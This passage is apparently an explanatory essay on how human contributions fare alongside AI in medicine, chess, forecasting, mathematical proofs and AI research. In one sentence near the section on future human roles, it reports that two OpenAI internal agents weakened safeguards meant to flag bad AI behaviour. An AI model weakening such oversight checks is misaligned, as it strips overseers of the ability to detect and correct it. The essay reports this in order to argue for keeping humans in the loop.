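A better AI can also make up for a less skilled checker. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor caught 80% of its errors, so errors got through in 1% of cases. If she catches only half the errors, but a new AI is wrong in 2% of cases, errors still get through in 1%. Her patients are no worse off on average, and she may have spent the time she saved on something more useful to them.

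But the average leaves out what happens when the AI isn't available and the patient depends on the doctor's skill alone. It also doesn't show whether she can catch some kinds of AI error but not others. If she can no longer recognise one rare disease and the AI misses it too, every patient with that disease gets a wrong result, even if the overall figures are good.

Practice without AI can preserve a skill, but it can also lead to worse results. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. At the detection rates in the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors who did one colonoscopy in ten without AI would find a polyp in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they could practise without it with no obvious harm to patients. Both groups could practise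 on recorded procedures without risk to anyone.

Simulators can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. It is hard to persuade a manager of this if they bought the system to save money.

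Workers can most safely give up a skill when the machine's failure is obvious and the work can stop until someone repairs it. Flying doesn't meet the second condition, because a pilot can't stop in mid-air. A hospital can postpone a colonoscopy, but it isn't obvious when the software overlooks an adenoma. The screen looks the same as it would if the bowel were healthy, so only a doctor who can still find adenomas herself will notice the mistake.

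## Does the human contribution last as AI improves?

A doctor adds something to the software only while she can find adenomas that it misses. If the software keeps improving, she may no longer find any. Licklider expected something like this, and proposed his partnership for the years before machines could do most of the thinking. Chess, forecasting, mathematics and AI research are further along than medicine, and they give some idea of what happens to the human contribution.

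### Chess teams

In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer, which Kasparov called "advanced chess". Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. They tied the six-game match 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, and he later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match is evidence of how computers changed the gap between the two players, but not of whether either played better than Fritz would have played alone.

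The more famous story comes from 2005, when an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398. In the standard rating system, a player's expected score against someone rated *d* points higher is

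1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Cramton could therefore expect about one draw in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2600, so his own strength at chess can hardly explain the win. Kasparov thought the two won because they were unusually good at directing their computers and comparing the programs' suggestions, and that this skill outweighed the grandmasters' knowledge.

He may have been right, but one tournament can't prove that good method beats expertise, even though people often retell the story as proof. Nobody tested the amateurs' method separately from their hardware or their luck. Ozymandias (2019), who wrote a history of these contests for a chess forum, gives a more ordinary reason why grandmasters had seemed unbeatable before then. Groups of players had been isolated from one another, and amateurs had no prize money to play for, until eight freestyle tournaments were held between 2005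 and 2008.

The tournaments offer some evidence that human help improved the play of computers at the time. *The Rise and Fall*, another online history, notes that programs could enter with no human operator. Kasparov wrote that even Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a laptop.

The evidence for later years is thinner. In 2014 the technology writer Kevin Kelly reported that mixed teams had won 53 games in a freestyle contest and programs alone had won 42. These counts are weak evidence without the number of games each side played, because the mixed teams would have the worse record if they had played twice as many games as the programs.

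Since then, programs have become so strong that the world champion would have almost no chance against one. A person can improve on such a program only by changing its moves and being right more often than wrong, as with a radiologist who overrules an AI. The human share of the moves has therefore probably fallen close to zero, though this conclusion rests mostly on the programs' strength. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly all top-level games end in draws. These draws can't confirm the conclusion, because two perfect players might draw every game whether or not a person was helping one of them.

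### Forecasting contests

Forecasters estimate how likely an event is and are scored once the outcome is known. AI systems took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, which ended in September 2026, AFP reported. No AI had won it before. In the previous contest, people came first and second and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

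A Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the rankings. They also favor forecasters who answer every question, which a bot can always do. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026. Among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, below the middle.

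Metaculus runs a better comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
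| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about 94% of the time. But the bots aren't clearly ahead. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

The tie may say more about augmentation than it seems to. The forecaster de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. If the ten professionals did so, the contest was between people with AI and AI alone, and the people added too little to detect. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. A year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people.)

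In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI had probably matched "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from July 2024, when the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. This is a fair objection to ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to Wilson's results, because the professionals in that comparison were answering current questions.

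Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining superforecasters with AI. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the idea. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI that did worse than the consensus of prediction markets, where people bet on events. Combining the AI's forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone, so a weaker forecaster can still improve a stronger one.

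This works because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate wheat harvests, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Giving the weaker one a little weight improves the estimate when

correlation between their errors < stronger one's typical error ÷ weaker one's typical error

If the person's typical error is 12% and the correlation is 0.6, her best share of the mixture changes like this as the AI improves:

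| AI's typical error | Best weight on the person | Typical error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 28% | 9.6% |
| 8% | 7% | 8.0% |
| 6% | 0% | 6.0% |

A skilled worker still contributes for a while after the AI starts to outperform her, but her contribution shrinks and eventually disappears. If she and the AI read the same reports, their errors will be more alike and she will stop being useful sooner. If she has information the AI lacks, for example from talking to farmers, she may stay useful for longer.

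People don't combine forecasts as neatly as this formula does. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study on the betting site Polymarket. Most people either deferred to the AI and did as well as it did, or used it to confirm a guess they had already made and did worse than the AI alone. A minority reasoned with it properly and matched or beat the market.

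That minority is the best hope for augmentation in this field, but Ming's best forecasters would have to beat the market again on new questions, because a few people in any large group will beat it by luck. *The copier line* looked at 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 did worse than the market price they could see, while none demonstrably beat it.

### Two proofs in number theory

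A mathematician has to choose a problem, decide on an approach, work out the proof and check it. AI has taken over some of these tasks faster than others.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He chose the problem, which he had hoped to solve since he was a student, and guided the approach. After he and Claude found a simpler setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, he steered the work towards a harder setting that resembled it.

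Claude did more and more of the proving. By Alpöge's account, it outpaced him near the end and made dozens of suggestions that astonished him. One step required a chain of constructions, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Part of the argument is in an area where Alpöge has little expertise, and he announced the proof before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics.

He could do that because a computer did the checking. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no paper, only code in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The mathematician Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* how he checked all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, on university servers. A second, independently written checking program also found no errors. On 25 November a group at Anthropic,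 again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six checking programs accepted it.

People still had to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it is given. That check involves reading five theorems and the definitions behind them, which is far less work than reading 17 million lines. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run his check, so AI helped with this too.

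A fifth job, understanding the proof, is unfinished. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI tools. His working draft of 22 November still reduces the theorem to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. The Lean code contains the missing proofs, but nobody has yet written the whole argument in a form that a mathematician could comfortably read.

In a second, similar example, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture on 2 December. The conjecture predicts the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups. Radar Digital reports that a team of AI agents did the work using an internal version of the company's Gemini 4 model, that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and that a computer checked the main theorems. Pagano had already spent years on closely related questions.

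In both cases, an expert in the field guided the AI. This fits the idea that expertise remains valuable for choosing a direction, but it doesn't show that the expert was necessary. To test that, someone would have to give the same AI the same problem with a less knowledgeable guide, or with none. We also depend on Alpöge's memory and records to know who contributed what, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

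Checking a proof takes more human effort when it isn't written in Lean. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lean would have rejected an argument with that error.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

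AI research has goals that are harder to write down than a theorem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often AI agents finish the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. These are the estimated success rates without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
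| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% |

(The last two figures cover 1 August to 18 October.)

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures can't show how much the agents improved. Agents could succeed more often because researchers have learned what they are good at, or less often because researchers have become more ambitious. The figures also leave out the tasks researchers kept for themselves.

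People have more left to do than a 46% success rate might suggest. If a project requires four such tasks in a row, and success on each is independent of the others, agents working alone would complete it about 4% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, they would need a success rate above 97% on each task. But ten minutes of a researcher's help may be enough to rescue a task that would have taken her three hours.

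The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings used to produce the figure.

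### Where the human part might go

Some people expect the human contribution to shrink to nothing. The best case for this view is chess, where people once improved a program's play and now probably add almost nothing. In forecasting, the best bots went from losing badly to tying in about a year. AI research gives weaker support, since people still step in on most of the longer tasks, but their share is falling fast. If the wheat example is a fair guide, the human contribution would fade gradually, and a company might not notice when it reached zero.

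Others expect people to move from doing the work to setting goals and judging results. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof and the work of OpenAI's researchers both look like this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, reports that the best agents perform poorly when nobody has defined the problem for them. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases from other sciences in which agents updated old programs and much of the scientists' work shifted from writing code to verifying the results.

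This forecast could be wrong, because judgement may not stay human either. Chess players once thought that computers would calculate while people supplied the strategy, but programs then became better at strategy too. Even if goals and judgement do stay with people, a few people may be able to supply them, so the role could last while most of those who held it lose their place. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep their best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

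A third possibility is that people keep a role in the work because other people want them to, or because the law requires it. Chess supports this forecast in addition to the first one. Tournaments ban computer help, and millions of people follow human players whom a phone could beat. But spectators value a chess game because people are playing it, and hardly anyone values a blood test for that reason. For doctors, the law is likely to matter more than public preference, as in Utah, where every AI prescription is issued under a doctor's licence.

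A legal rule can keep a person in the process without giving her much to contribute. In the last stage of the Utah acne pilot, most prescriptions will go out before any doctor has looked at them. But people may have a reason to stay involved that is unrelated to accuracy on the task. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A person who writes worse code than the agent can still stop it from doing that, if she notices. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

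These forecasts can all be right about different parts of the same job. A hospital might let AI read the clearly normal scans, leave doctors to discuss treatment with patients, and have a doctor sign the report because the law requires it.

### Fields where answers are harder to check

Results in chess, forecasting and mathematics can be checked reliably, unlike those of most skilled work. A game ends, an event happens or doesn't, and Lean accepts a proof or rejects it. Developers can therefore train an AI on millions of attempts with a reliable score for each, and users can trust a result without trusting whatever produced it. Alpöge could publish a proof he didn't fully understand, but a doctor can't responsibly use a treatment plan she doesn't fully understand, because no program can verify that it is right.

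This suggests that people will keep a larger share of the work for longer in medicine, law and management. A doctor's problem can change during treatment, as when the frail man who wants to stay at home changes his mind during his daughter's visit. But ease of checking doesn't explain everything. Programmers can at least test whether the code that runs models for users works and how fast it is, yet OpenAI's agents did worst on this code. How much an agent needs to know about the existing system may be just as important. Such knowledge mattered for the programmers in METR's first trial.

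Radiology shows the risk of predicting a job's future from what AI can do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A Knowable Magazine article from August 2026, listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that AI had changed radiologists' work but not replaced them.

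Hospitals have many reasons to keep radiologists, including staffing rules, legal liability and the parts of the job that don't involve reading scans, so keeping them doesn't settle whether they still improve the results. In chess, anyone can measure what a person adds by comparing the program's scores with and without her help. To make the same comparison, a hospital would have to follow thousands of patients for years, and by then it would probably be using a different AI.
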